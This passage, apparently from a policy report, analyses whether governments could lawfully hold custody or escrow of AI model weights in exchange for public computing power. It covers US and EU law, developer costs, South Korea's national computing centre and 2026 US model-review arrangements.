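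If officials need a court order to get access, they must first give a reason, and a judge can limit the order to one purpose, such as keeping a hospital service running. This requirement works best for a rare event like the release of an escrow deposit, when the developer can appear and object. It is weaker if the judge hears only the government's side in secret. The judge also cannot supervise every later request to the model, so enforcing the limits would still depend on the logs.

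Requiring several key-holders is the strongest of these checks because it can prevent access rather than only record it, as long as the government does not control enough of them to open the deposit alone. The Clipper chip's two key-holders were both in the executive branch, so they gave little protection against abuse the executive itself wanted. Even independent key-holders cannot control what happens to the weights after they open the deposit.

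All of these checks need public rules that outsiders can compare with what officials do. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing advanced models, and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. If the terms of a custody scheme were secret, courts and auditors would have little to enforce.

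Requiring several key-holders to agree suits escrow better than exclusive custody. An encrypted deposit stays closed until they agree to open it, and nobody may ask them to for years. A hosted model's machines need the key every time they restart. The key-holders could not meet for each restart, so software would have to approve it automatically, after attestation showed that the machine was running the agreed version with its filters in place. That would stop an official from secretly starting an unfiltered copy, unless the government used its physical control of the chips to defeat the protection.

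## Could a government lawfully demand custody?

In the United States and the European Union, a government can probably make custody a condition of free computing power, as long as the developer accepts it before training starts. A demand made after training, or a law that makes developers hand over weights for nothing, would face much stronger objections, and the government might have to pay compensation. Either way, the government should name the weights explicitly, because the existing rules on publicly funded work fit AI models badly.

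### What US grant rules let the government obtain

The main US rule is the *Intangible property* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200.315), which leaves ownership of a grant's results with the recipient. The government may still "obtain, reproduce, publish, or otherwise use" data produced under the award, and may authorise others to use it for federal purposes.

The section does not define "data", but a plain reading covers weights because they are recorded numbers that a computer produces during the funded work. A developer could reply that the rule is about research records and cite the section's exclusion of trade secrets from "research data". That exclusion applies to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, not to the government's own right to obtain data.

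Some departments have their own versions. The Interior Department's rule, *What are the requirements for availability of data?* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists "models" among the results the government may obtain, though its drafters probably meant simulations of rivers or wildlife. The general grant rule does not automatically cover companies, but a Defense Department rule for companies, quoted in Authors Alliance's *LPOA—Appendix B* (2024), gives the government a similar right to data "first produced under an award" unless the department waives it.

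A developer that receives only free computing time may not have an award. Federal rules count grants, cooperative agreements and donated property as financial assistance, and add a catch-all for other kinds. Computing time is a service, and it is unclear whether the catch-all covers it. National laboratories usually admit outside users under a separate user agreement, so that agreement's data terms may matter more than the grant rule.

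### What procurement contracts add

The government gets stronger rights when it buys work under a contract. The standard civilian clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-General* (2014), defines data as recorded information in any form, including software. It gives the government unlimited rights in data first produced under the contract, including the right to publish them. The developer may withhold software it developed at its own expense. But if it delivers weights without a restrictive marking, the government gets unlimited rights in those too, although the developer normally has six months to ask to add one.

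In defence contracts, the government's rights depend on who paid. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* has set out the rules since February 2026:

| Who paid for the software | The government's rights | What it could do with the example model |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited | Run it, change it and publish it |
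| Both | Government purposes only, normally for five years, then unlimited | Run and change it for public work, but not use it commercially until the period ends |
| The developer alone | Restricted | Run it on one computer at a time, unless the contract allows more |

Restricted rights would not be enough to run the example model, which needs 25 chips and therefore at least four ordinary eight-chip machines. Five years is also a long wait for commercial rights. On the earlier assumptions, the model's remaining profit would be less than $60,000 by then.

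These categories depend on which costs the developer charges to a government contract, so they don't count free supercomputer time. A developer that paid its own engineers could argue that it developed the example model entirely at private expense, even though it used $100 million of public computing.

It is also unclear whether weights are software. The defence definition of software covers programs, algorithms and related material but excludes databases, and a file of weights resembles both a program and a database. Evans and Conroy (2024), in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, point out that the Pentagon may have no rights to a database that contains no scientific or technical information.

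Further training makes the problem worse, because a developer that trains its existing model on an agency's data may be unable to show which parts changed. Evans and Conroy warn that under civilian rules, if the contract provides for delivery, even a slight update to the weights could arguably give the government unlimited rights in the whole model. The National Law Review also treats ownership of fine-tuned weights as an open question.

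The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed an AI clause in 2026 that would divide ownership of the systems it covers. Contractors would keep their base models, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Changes from training or fine-tuning would count as "custom developments", according to LexBlog, and the government would own these, according to IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026). The government could then own changes that work only with a base model it does not own. Its licence to use the complete system would be irrevocable but last only as long as the contract.

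According to older guidance in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data and Copyrights*, a data-rights clause does not specify what the contractor must deliver, so the contract must specify that separately.

The closest existing power to custody is deferred ordering. The Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules (DFARS) includes a clause, *Deferred Ordering of Technical Data or Computer Software* (1988), that lets the department order any software generated under a contract until three years after it accepts the other deliverables. The Pentagon pays only for converting, copying and delivering the files. The 2026 rules keep the three-year period. If a defence contract paid for the example model and included this clause, the Pentagon could demand the weights even if they weren't listed as a deliverable, provided that weights count as software or technical data. The developer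 would still keep its own copy.

Developers can avoid many of these rules by selling a commercial product. The DFARS's *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights* limits the government to the rights in the licence when it acquires commercial software. Defence officials generally may not require a company to give up rights in privately developed software to win a contract, though they may negotiate for more rights.

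### Trade secrets and the Monsanto case

The leading American case on giving the government secrets in return for a benefit concerned pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling its pesticides. The EPA could later use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish much of it. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

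The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) established that this protection covers trade secrets. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended on the law in force when the company submitted its data:

- Before October 1972, the law did not mention how the EPA could use or disclose the data. Monsanto could not reasonably have expected secrecy, so there was no taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that qualified as trade secrets. Using or disclosing them in breach of that guarantee could be a taking.
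- From October 1978, the law set out when the EPA could use and disclose the data. Monsanto knew the terms and submitted the data anyway, so there was no taking.

The condition also had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Where a taking did occur, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not get a court order to stop the EPA.

Applied to weights in escrow, the ruling suggests these results:

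| Terms at the time of deposit | What the government does later | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It may run the model after a breach | Runs the model after a breach | No taking |
| No terms on government use | Runs the model inside the government | Probably no taking |
| No terms on disclosure | Publishes the weights | Uncertain, but the ruling favours the government |
| A promise of secrecy | Publishes the weights under a later law | Probably a taking, with compensation due |

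A developer is therefore at risk if the law is silent on confidentiality. For the period when the law was silent, the U.S. Supreme Court majority gave Monsanto no protection against either internal use or publication of its secrets. A federal law that punishes officials for unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets did not amount to a promise of confidentiality. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part, argued that a company that accepts internal use of its secrets has not necessarily accepted their publication.

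Compensation would depend on how much market value the developer lost. Under the earlier profit assumptions, publishing the example model's weights a year after training would cost the developer about $15 million, compared with $60 million on the first day. A government might therefore be willing to break a promise of secrecy late in the model's life and pay the compensation.

The pesticide analogy fits escrow better than exclusive custody. Monsanto handed over data about its products and kept selling them. Under exclusive custody the developer gives up the product itself, so the government would need much clearer evidence that the developer had agreed.

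### A law that requires developers to hand over weights

The government's position is weaker if it offers no benefit in return for custody. The Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Finds Mandatory Copyright Deposit Requirement an Unconstitutional Taking* (2023) describes *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government required raisin growers to surrender part of their crop to sell the rest. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as a voluntary exchange, because selling produce is not a special benefit that the government grants.

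The US Copyright Office demanded copies of several hundred books from a very small publisher and threatened it with fines. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was a taking of private property because the publisher got nothing in return. The publisher already had copyright in the books and would keep it even if it refused to hand over the copies. The court did not decide whether the office could demand electronic copies, which would be a closer parallel to model weights.

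Free computing worth $100 million is a special benefit, so a custody condition looks more like *Monsanto* than *Horne*. It is less clear whether permission to sell a privately trained model is also a special benefit. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, so the answer could depend on how dangerous a court thought the model was.

In September 2025, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, to provide materials that could include training data, code and weights. A developer that did not comply could not offer the model outside the company. It would also face a fine of at least $1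 million a day, which would cancel the example model's expected profit in two months.

The example model might fall below the limit. If each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, 50 million chip-hours would come to about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Training on faster chips for the same number of hours could exceed the limit.

The bill does not promise confidentiality or require the department to return or delete the weights. After *Monsanto*, these omissions would make it harder for a developer to claim compensation if officials later used or disclosed the weights. The bill would also have the department study options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action.

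A demand for exclusive custody after training would be the clearest case of a taking, because the developer would lose its product under terms it had never accepted. The government would need legal authority to seize the weights and money to compensate the developer.

### Can a condition be unconstitutional even if the developer agrees?

American courts sometimes strike down conditions that require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a government benefit. Monsanto challenged a condition on selling pesticides on this ground, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that the government could regulate pesticides and that Monsanto had accepted the condition in order to sell them.

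Courts apply a stricter test when a city demands land in return for a building permit. The demand must relate to the effects of the building and be roughly proportional to them. It is unclear whether that test would extend to computing grants. If it does, a demand for custody of the example model would probably pass, since public computing produced it, but a demand for every other model the developer owned probably would not.

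Funding conditions that affect speech raise a separate problem. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight HIV/AIDS. The government may decide what its own programme pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that programme.

Whether weights are speech is unsettled. US appeals courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, and no person chose them individually, but developers may argue that publishing them shares research and that their training choices shape what the model writes. Courts have also allowed more regulation of what code does than of the ideas in it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the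 question open but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

If weights are speech, exclusive custody is more vulnerable to legal challenge than escrow because it stops the developer from publishing its own model. Protections for the developer might include clear written criteria, a deadline for officials to decide on a request to publish, and quick access to a judge. Whether or not weights are speech, the government could not use custody to punish criticism, as the San Francisco court's ruling for Anthropic illustrates.

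### If the developer goes bankrupt

When an American company goes bankrupt, its trade secrets pass to the trustee who manages its property, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto*. The trustee may want to sell the weights to pay creditors, and may also reject continuing contracts, including the licence that lets the government use the model.

Rejection was once a serious danger for licensees. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that a company lost its right to use a metal-coating process when the bankrupt owner rejected the licence. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which would work as follows for a weight escrow:

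1. The trustee rejects the licence.
2. The government chooses between treating the licence as ended and keeping its rights to the model as it existed when the bankruptcy began.
3. If it keeps them, it continues to pay any royalties due and gives up the right to deduct its losses from those payments.
4. On written request, the trustee must provide the weights if the agreement entitles the government to them, and may not stop the escrow agent from releasing them.

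Section 365(n) covers trade secrets and copyrighted works, so secret weights should qualify. But the trustee does not have to supply new versions, fix faults or keep engineers on hand.

US courts generally will not enforce a clause that takes away a company's property just because it has filed for bankruptcy, so the government should not rely on an insolvency trigger that transfers ownership of the weights at that point. It is safer to grant the licence at signing and postpone its use until a release. The withdrawal-of-service trigger also helps, because it does not depend on the bankruptcy filing.

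If the developer goes bankrupt, exclusive custody depends more on who owns the weights. If the developer owns them and the government only stores them, the trustee can ask the court to order their return. If the government has owned them from the start and licensed them to the developer, only the licence belongs to the bankrupt company. A lender could also have a claim to the weights if the developer pledged them as security. The federal grant rule forbids a recipient from pledging property acquired under an award without the agency's approval, but an agreement outside that rule would need its own ban on pledging the weights.

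Other countries may give licensees less protection. Germany, for example, has no equivalent of section 365(n), and an insolvency administrator there can choose not to continue a licence.

### European rules on results and state aid

Recipients of grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, own the results they produce, so public funding does not automatically give the EU ownership of a model. The grant agreement can let the funding body object to a transfer of those results to a company outside the participating countries. This gives the EU some influence over a sale abroad even if it doesn't hold the weights. If a developer receives only computing time, any rights the EU has over the model depend on the access agreement instead.

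EuroHPC's founding regulation of 2021 distinguishes research from commercial use. It required commercial users to pay market prices and capped their use at 20% of the EU's share of each machine's time, but gave small companies free access for some innovation. The AI Factories have since opened more time to industry. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) would also allow security applications on EuroHPC machines. This could matter if a government wanted to use a hosted model for more than civilian services.

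State-aid law limits what EU governments may give to companies. A measure is state aid if it uses state resources, gives selected companies an advantage, and threatens to distort competition and trade between member states. Such aid needs the Commission's approval or an exemption. Money that EU bodies distribute is generally not state aid if national governments have no say in how it is distributed. An award of computing time from the EU's share of a supercomputer is therefore easier to defend than one from a national share.

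The planned AI Gigafactories, a larger class of publicly supported computing centre, illustrate the difference. Under guidance from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, member states take no part in selecting consortia, partly so that the choice does not count as theirs. In return for their funding, the EU and the member states each receive a share of the computing capacity over five years, and each state decides how to use its share. If a ministry gave some of that capacity to a favoured developer, the decision would clearly be the state's.

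Under the EU's general exemption as amended in 2023, a state may normally cover 25% of the cost of developing a new product, or 45% for a small company. It may add 15 percentage points if the company shares the results widely, for instance as open-source software. A small developer that released the example model could therefore receive up to $60 million towards $100 million of computing. But the Commission must individually approve aid for this kind of development above €25 million per company and project. Under exclusive custody, the developer would probably lose the extra 15 points because it could not release the model.

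A developer that pays the market price for computing receives no aid. It could pay partly in kind, for example by giving hospitals a service with a clear commercial value. Custody is harder to count as payment, because a private investor would not normally trade computing for the power to enforce safety promises.

Hosting can be a second subsidy, so if the developer sells answers from government-run machines, the computing centre should charge it a market price or the state should find an exemption. The centre may also need permission for its own funding if it competes with commercial cloud companies. EU guidance lets a public research facility use up to 20% of its yearly capacity for commercial activity, but only if that activity is closely tied to the facility's main work, so a national chatbot service might not qualify.

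The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means to evaluate it, but does not entitle the Commission to keep the model. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when a public authority deprives someone of property, so demanding exclusive custody after training would be expensive in Europe as well.

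### The clauses a custody agreement needs

The government and the developer should sign the agreement before the first training run. It should include at least these terms:

- A statement that the developer accepts custody or escrow in return for a stated amount of computing, with the legal authority for the condition and the public purpose it serves.
- A definition of the weights that covers checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and compressed copies, whether or not a court would call them data or software. It should also say which later models fall under the agreement.
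- The owner of the weights, and a licence that starts on signing even if the government may use it only after a release.
- A delivery schedule covering the weights and the software needed to run them, with the correct restrictive marking on every file.
- A list of permitted government uses and of the people who may have access, with separate rules for internal use, sharing with contractors and publication.
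- The release triggers, with an independent decision-maker and a deadline for each step.
- Insolvency terms that link the escrow agreement to the licence for section 365(n), and a ban on pledging the weights to lenders without the government's consent.
- The price of the computing and hosting, and in the EU the state-aid exemption or approval that covers each.
- An end date, with a duty to return or delete the government's copies, and a formula for compensation if the government uses the weights in a way the agreement does not allow.

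## What would custody cost developers, and would they accept it?

A start-up with no other way to train a large model would probably accept government custody of its weights. A leading AI company would probably refuse, because it can pay for its own computing and has a more valuable model to lose. Most commercial objections to custody are sound. Several have good answers, but these usually require the government to spend money or give up some control.

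### Running a business on a research machine

Research supercomputers are badly suited to commercial services. Scientists queue their jobs and can usually tolerate a few days of maintenance, but a developer selling access to a model needs chips around the clock, and more of them at busy times.

Suppose the example model gives 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day, and each group of 30 chips generates 10,000 tokens a second. The service would need 12 groups, or 360 chips, on average and perhaps 1,000 chips at peak times. Those 1,000 chips would use up a EuroHPC Fast Lane award of 50,000 chip-hours in 50 hours. According to LUMI, a company that needs a larger award has to apply by one of several cut-off dates. That schedule suits a planned training run but not a developer whose customers have doubled in a month.

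Reliability is also a problem. If the centre closes for two days of maintenance each month, the service is available 93% of the time. Business customers often expect 99.9%, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

The government could solve much of this by paying a cloud company to host the model on reserved machines. Companies such as Naver Cloud already run South Korea's publicly funded AI chips. At $2 an hour each, 1,000 chips cost $17.5 million a year. A second site would keep the service running during maintenance. The weights would be in a private company's building, so the government's control would depend on its encryption keys and contract.

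Machines also age quickly. Kim points out that AI chips become less attractive as faster, more efficient ones appear, and that an operator has to buy the next generation before recovering the cost of the last. If other developers moved to chips that halved the cost of an answer and the public centre did not, a developer using the centre would have to charge more than its competitors or earn less. The agreement could let the developer move the service to newer machines that meet the same security rules.

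### Waiting for approval

Under exclusive custody, a developer can't sell a new version until government staff have checked and installed it. Under the earlier profit assumptions, a 30-day wait would cost the developer of the example model about $6.5 million, or over a tenth of its expected profit. The wait would hurt the leading companies more because they replace their models so often. For example, 30 days is more than a third of the 84 days between Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor.

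Some updates need less scrutiny than others, however. Automatic tests could clear a new safety filter or a faster serving program within hours, while newly trained weights would need longer. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a deadline for federal reviews of new models, after which the developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. A custody agreement could use the same rule to keep an understaffed office from delaying updates. But the government would then need enough testers to finish on time, or it might have to let through a version that nobody had examined properly.

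### Secrets and customers

Staff at a hosting centre could learn how a model is built, how its serving software works and what customers use it for. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service raises similar concerns about the US government's voluntary reviews of new models. It warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about their designs, training data and safety tests, and that federal systems holding such details could attract attackers. If a secret leaked, a written promise of confidentiality would in some cases give the developer a claim to compensation, but it would not restore the secrecy.

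Developers already take a similar risk with cloud companies, some of which are also competitors. Amazon sells access to Claude, invests in Anthropic and makes its own AI models. If contracts, encryption and limits on staff access are enough for Anthropic to work with Amazon, they may be enough for a public centre. But a cloud company that misused one developer's secrets would frighten away others, and an unhappy developer could move its weights to a competing cloud, which it could not do under exclusive custody.

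Customers may object too. A foreign bank might refuse to send documents to a machine that another country's government controls, even if encryption prevented the operators from reading them. If a developer earned 30% of its income from foreign customers and lost half of that business, its total income would fall by 15%.

Private hosting doesn't fully protect customers from governments either. De Mooy observes that when Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026, customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off an important supplier. Some public hospitals and ministries might prefer a public host. Custody would therefore hurt a developer with mostly foreign or corporate customers much more than one that sells mainly to its own government.

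### What investors and buyers would pay

A company that buys an AI developer usually wants to run the models on its own machines, train them further and build them into its products. If it needed the government's consent for each of these, it would offer less. A bank would also lend less to a developer that could not pledge its weights as security.

Much of this discount would count the same costs twice, because investors would pay less partly because they expect outages and lost customers. They would also apply a discount for uncertainty about what officials might do later. If investors see a 10% chance each year that officials will stop the service for good, the expected profit for the example model alone falls from $60 million to about $56 million. The loss is small because the model earns most of its money early, before officials are likely to have acted.

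If custody also covered every later model, the company would have only a 35% chance of getting through ten years without a stoppage. Investors in a young company pay mainly for those later years, so they would probably care more about how many future models the agreement covered than about how strict its terms were for the first model.

Custody can still be a good deal for the founders, because free computing saves them from selling shares. If a start-up worth $300 million raised $100 million from investors to pay for chips, the investors would own a quarter of it. The founders might prefer to give the government custody of the weights instead.

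### When officials change the terms

Economists use the term "hold-up" for when one side makes an investment that is of little use outside the relationship, and the other side can then demand better terms. Once a developer has adapted its software to government machines and signed up customers there, it could not take the model elsewhere. Officials could then demand lower prices for ministries, or approve new versions only if the developer allowed uses it had refused before. A sensible developer would expect this and ask for better terms at the start, or decline to take part.

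Events in the United States in 2026 would not reassure developers. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. That part of the order expressly did not authorize a compulsory licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of the open launch it had planned. Officials approved a wider launch in July.

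Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The export controls also did not strictly break the order, because its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves departments' legal powers untouched. For a developer considering custody, this means that a government that promises not to use one power remains free to use others.

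The developer's best protection would be a penalty for the government if it broke the custody agreement. The agreement could fix the price of hosting, list the permitted uses and set compensation in advance. It could also require an independent agent to give the developer a copy of the weights if the government closed the service or broke the agreement. The agent would need a copy from the start, but encrypting it with a split key would keep the added risk of theft very small. A government worried about dangerous uses of the model might still refuse to ever let a usable copy leave its control.

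### Who would accept?

A developer that cares about money should accept custody if public computing adds more to its business, beyond its best alternative, than custody takes away:

*P* − *A* > *C*

Here *P* is what the developer would earn from the model with free public computing and no custody, *A* is what it would earn from its best alternative, and *C* is the cost of custody. *C* includes everything described above, from outages to the chance that officials change the terms.

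Two invented cases show how the condition works. Their figures replace the $60 million profit assumed earlier, and in both, custody costs the developer 40% of what the model would earn.

| | Start-up with no other finance | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings with free computing (*P*) | $150 million | $1 billion |
| Earnings from the best alternative (*A*) | Nothing | $900 million |
| What public computing adds (*P* − *A*) | $150 million | $100 million |
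| Cost of custody (*C*) | $60 million | $400 million |
| Result of accepting | Gains $90 million | Loses $300 million |

The start-up can't train the model without help, so everything the model earns counts as a gain. The laboratory would train its model anyway, so public computing only saves it $100 million. That saving is fixed, while the cost of custody rises with the model's earnings. If custody costs 40% of earnings, a developer that can pay for its own training would take the $100 million only if it expected the model to earn less than $250 million.

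The most capable models generally earn the most, and the companies that make them can usually pay for their own chips, so the developers a government most wants to bind are the most likely to refuse. A developer that expects its model to fail has little to lose from custody, so a government that made the offer to everyone could end up guarding weak models. It would need to screen applicants, for example by reviewing their earlier work.

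Even the start-up might reject custody if a cloud company offered it chips for shares. If the founders would still earn $110 million after giving up those shares, public computing would add only $40 million, less than the $60 million cost of custody. The start-up would switch to private finance if such an offer left the founders with more than $90 million. A government may therefore be able to get a developer to accept custody while it is small, but not to keep it in the arrangement once it succeeds.

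Developers' actual decisions fit this pattern, although the two clearest examples did not involve custody of weights. Sarvam gave the Indian government a claim to shares in return for chips. Anthropic refused to drop its last restrictions on military use even though it stood to lose a $200 million contract.

A government could try to change the laboratory's mind by offering more, but it would need to supply over $400 million of computing. A model trained with four times as much computing would probably earn more, so custody of it would also cost the laboratory more. A chip shortage could help, because a laboratory that can't rent 20,000 chips anywhere may value them well above the market price. Access to confidential records could also help, since no cloud company can sell it. Otherwise the government would have to make refusal more expensive by law, and the laboratory would no longer have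 a free choice.

### How much computing power can governments offer?

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 machines and found that companies' share of their combined performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The sample covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of world capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. In March 2025 the largest machine, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips, eight times as many as EuroHPC JU expects its largest AI Factories to have.

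South Korea's government, which has spent heavily for the country's size, assigned 16,832 of the GPUs it funded in 2025 and 2026 to public uses. If it gave all of them to the developer of the example model, training would take about 124 days at the speed assumed earlier. Training would take less time on newer chips, but every university and start-up in the programme would still have to wait.

The first of those purchases cost 1.46 trillion won, or around $1.1 billion, according to the OECD. Kim puts the second at 2.08 trillion won, which brings the total to about $2.5 billion. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on computing in a little over three weeks. Private investment inside South Korea is also larger. AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA*, a company press release, describes a $10 billion expansion of a data centre in Sejong,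 with up to $9 billion coming from the investment firm Brookfield. That project costs about four times as much as the two government purchases combined, though the amounts are not fully comparable because a data centre also needs buildings and a power supply.

Public capacity is growing too. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans to work with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory. A government that controlled such a machine could offer a leading developer enough computing time to be worth considering, if it was willing to turn away most of the scientists who wanted to use the machine.

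The EU's planned AI Gigafactories may give large companies another way to avoid conditions. According to internal documents described in *EU AI industrial facilities envisage treating compute access as currency* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the centres could allocate computing in proportion to each party's investment. They would also guarantee some for start-ups, small companies and European projects that develop open models. A large company could then get computing by investing, without promising anything about its weights.

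### South Korea's search for a partner

In 2025 the South Korean government sought private partners to fund and build a National AI Computing Center. In its first two tenders, in May and June, it wanted public institutions to control the project by owning 51% of the company that would run the centre, and nobody bid. In September it cut the public share to below 30%. A consortium led by the IT company Samsung SDS then made the only bid.

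The government selected the consortium in May 2026, according to MLex's *Samsung SDS-led group selected for South Korea's national AI computing center* (2026). The initial investment was 400 billion won, of which 116 billion (29%) was public money.

The government changed several other terms along with the public ownership share, so this case doesn't show that companies refuse majority public ownership. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* describes the original terms, which were harsh. The government would have invested at most 200 billion won in a project worth trillions. If the joint company closed down, the private partners would have had to buy the public stake, with interest. Companies also complained about their liability for losses and doubted that the centre would make money.

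The third tender removed the duty to buy the public stake and a requirement that half the centre's AI chips be Korean by 2030. It also let the private partners set their own prices. The government raised the tax credit for such investments from 1–10% to 15–25%, as Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* reports. The tender succeeded, but it is impossible to tell from one case which of these changes mattered most.

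Kim argues that the original plan gave private investors the obligations of an operator but not the authority. As minority shareholders, they would have had to buy equipment that loses value quickly and serve universities and start-ups that could not pay full prices. A developer under exclusive custody could make a similar complaint, since customers would hold it responsible for a service it did not control. But the Korean companies also had to provide most of the money, whereas under custody the government would supply the most expensive input. Developers might therefore accept more state control than these tenders suggest.

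South Korea got its centre by giving up a majority stake and relying on contracts instead. Kim notes that the government has not published those contracts in full, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the government's consent or how much capacity the centre must keep for public users when commercial demand rises.

### What American developers have agreed to

Leading American developers have agreed to let the government examine their models before release, but no public evidence shows that they give it the weights to keep. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may give the government "access" to its most advanced models for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release them to other trusted partners. The order requires protection for confidential information and intellectual property but does not mention weights.

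The administration worked out the details in a framework it has kept secret. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August 2026 and agreed to it. It is unclear how many have since submitted a model. Later that month, the deputy director of the National Security Agency, which decides which models the order covers, did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

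People briefed on the framework told Axios that the models would be in "high-security environments" during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them. This doesn't settle who would hold the weights. The environments could belong to the government, the developer or a cloud company, and access could mean only that officials send questions to a model on the developer's own machines.

Earlier testing arrangements are no clearer. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI, NIST's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. If one of these has no outside connection, someone has to install a copy of the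 weights inside it, as with Claude Gov. Developers may therefore have handed over some weights temporarily, but they would have kept their own copies.

One reported term does resemble exclusive custody. Axios' sources said "employees" would have limited access to a model during the 30 days, and Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If Nolan is right, companies have agreed to restrict their own use of a finished model for up to a month while officials examine it. That would be the closest any leading developer is known to have come to voluntarily giving up control of its model.

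The framework offers no free computing in return. Under the invented figures above, delaying the large laboratory's model by 30 days would cost it up to $108 million. Officials asked for models that are nearly ready for release, so little of the review would overlap with the company's own preparations.

Developers may have agreed because refusing seemed worse. The law firm Skadden warned its clients that companies that stayed out could find it harder to win government contracts and become "trusted partners" with early access to other models. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, also points out that the order contains no penalty for staying out. De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and they had just watched Anthropic lose its newest models for almost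 three weeks. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would accept custody in exchange for computing alone.

Developers can also avoid the reviews by publishing their weights, because the framework covers only closed models. But Nolan reports that some smaller companies dislike being left out, since customers may prefer a closed model that the government has examined.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish their own findings, though OpenAI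 can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Both companies kept custody of their models. The evaluators can discover a problem and tell the public about it, but they can't stop a release. This suggests leading developers will tolerate quite close inspection as long as they decide what happens to the weights. A government that mainly wants to know whether a developer keeps its safety promises could ask for similar access, which would burden the developer much less than custody.

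### Milder terms

More developers might accept custody if it were shorter, covered less or could be ended for a fee. The table shows how several versions would affect the start-up and the large laboratory. Under the table's assumptions, custody costs a developer 40% of whatever the model earns while custody lasts, and the model's remaining earnings halve every six months. Escrow is assumed to cost 2% of total earnings, which covers the agent, the tests and the risk of a leak.

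| Terms | Cost to the start-up | Cost to the laboratory | Does the laboratory gain from accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive custody for the model's whole life | $60 million | $400 million | No |
| Custody for one year | $45 million | $300 million | No |
| Custody for six months | $30 million | $200 million | No |
| Custody of one version, until a successor replaces it | $45 million | $109 million | No, but only just |
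| Custody for the first 30 days of sales | $6 million | $43 million | Yes |
| Escrow only | $3 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Custody with a $100 million buy-out | $60 million | $100 million | It breaks even |

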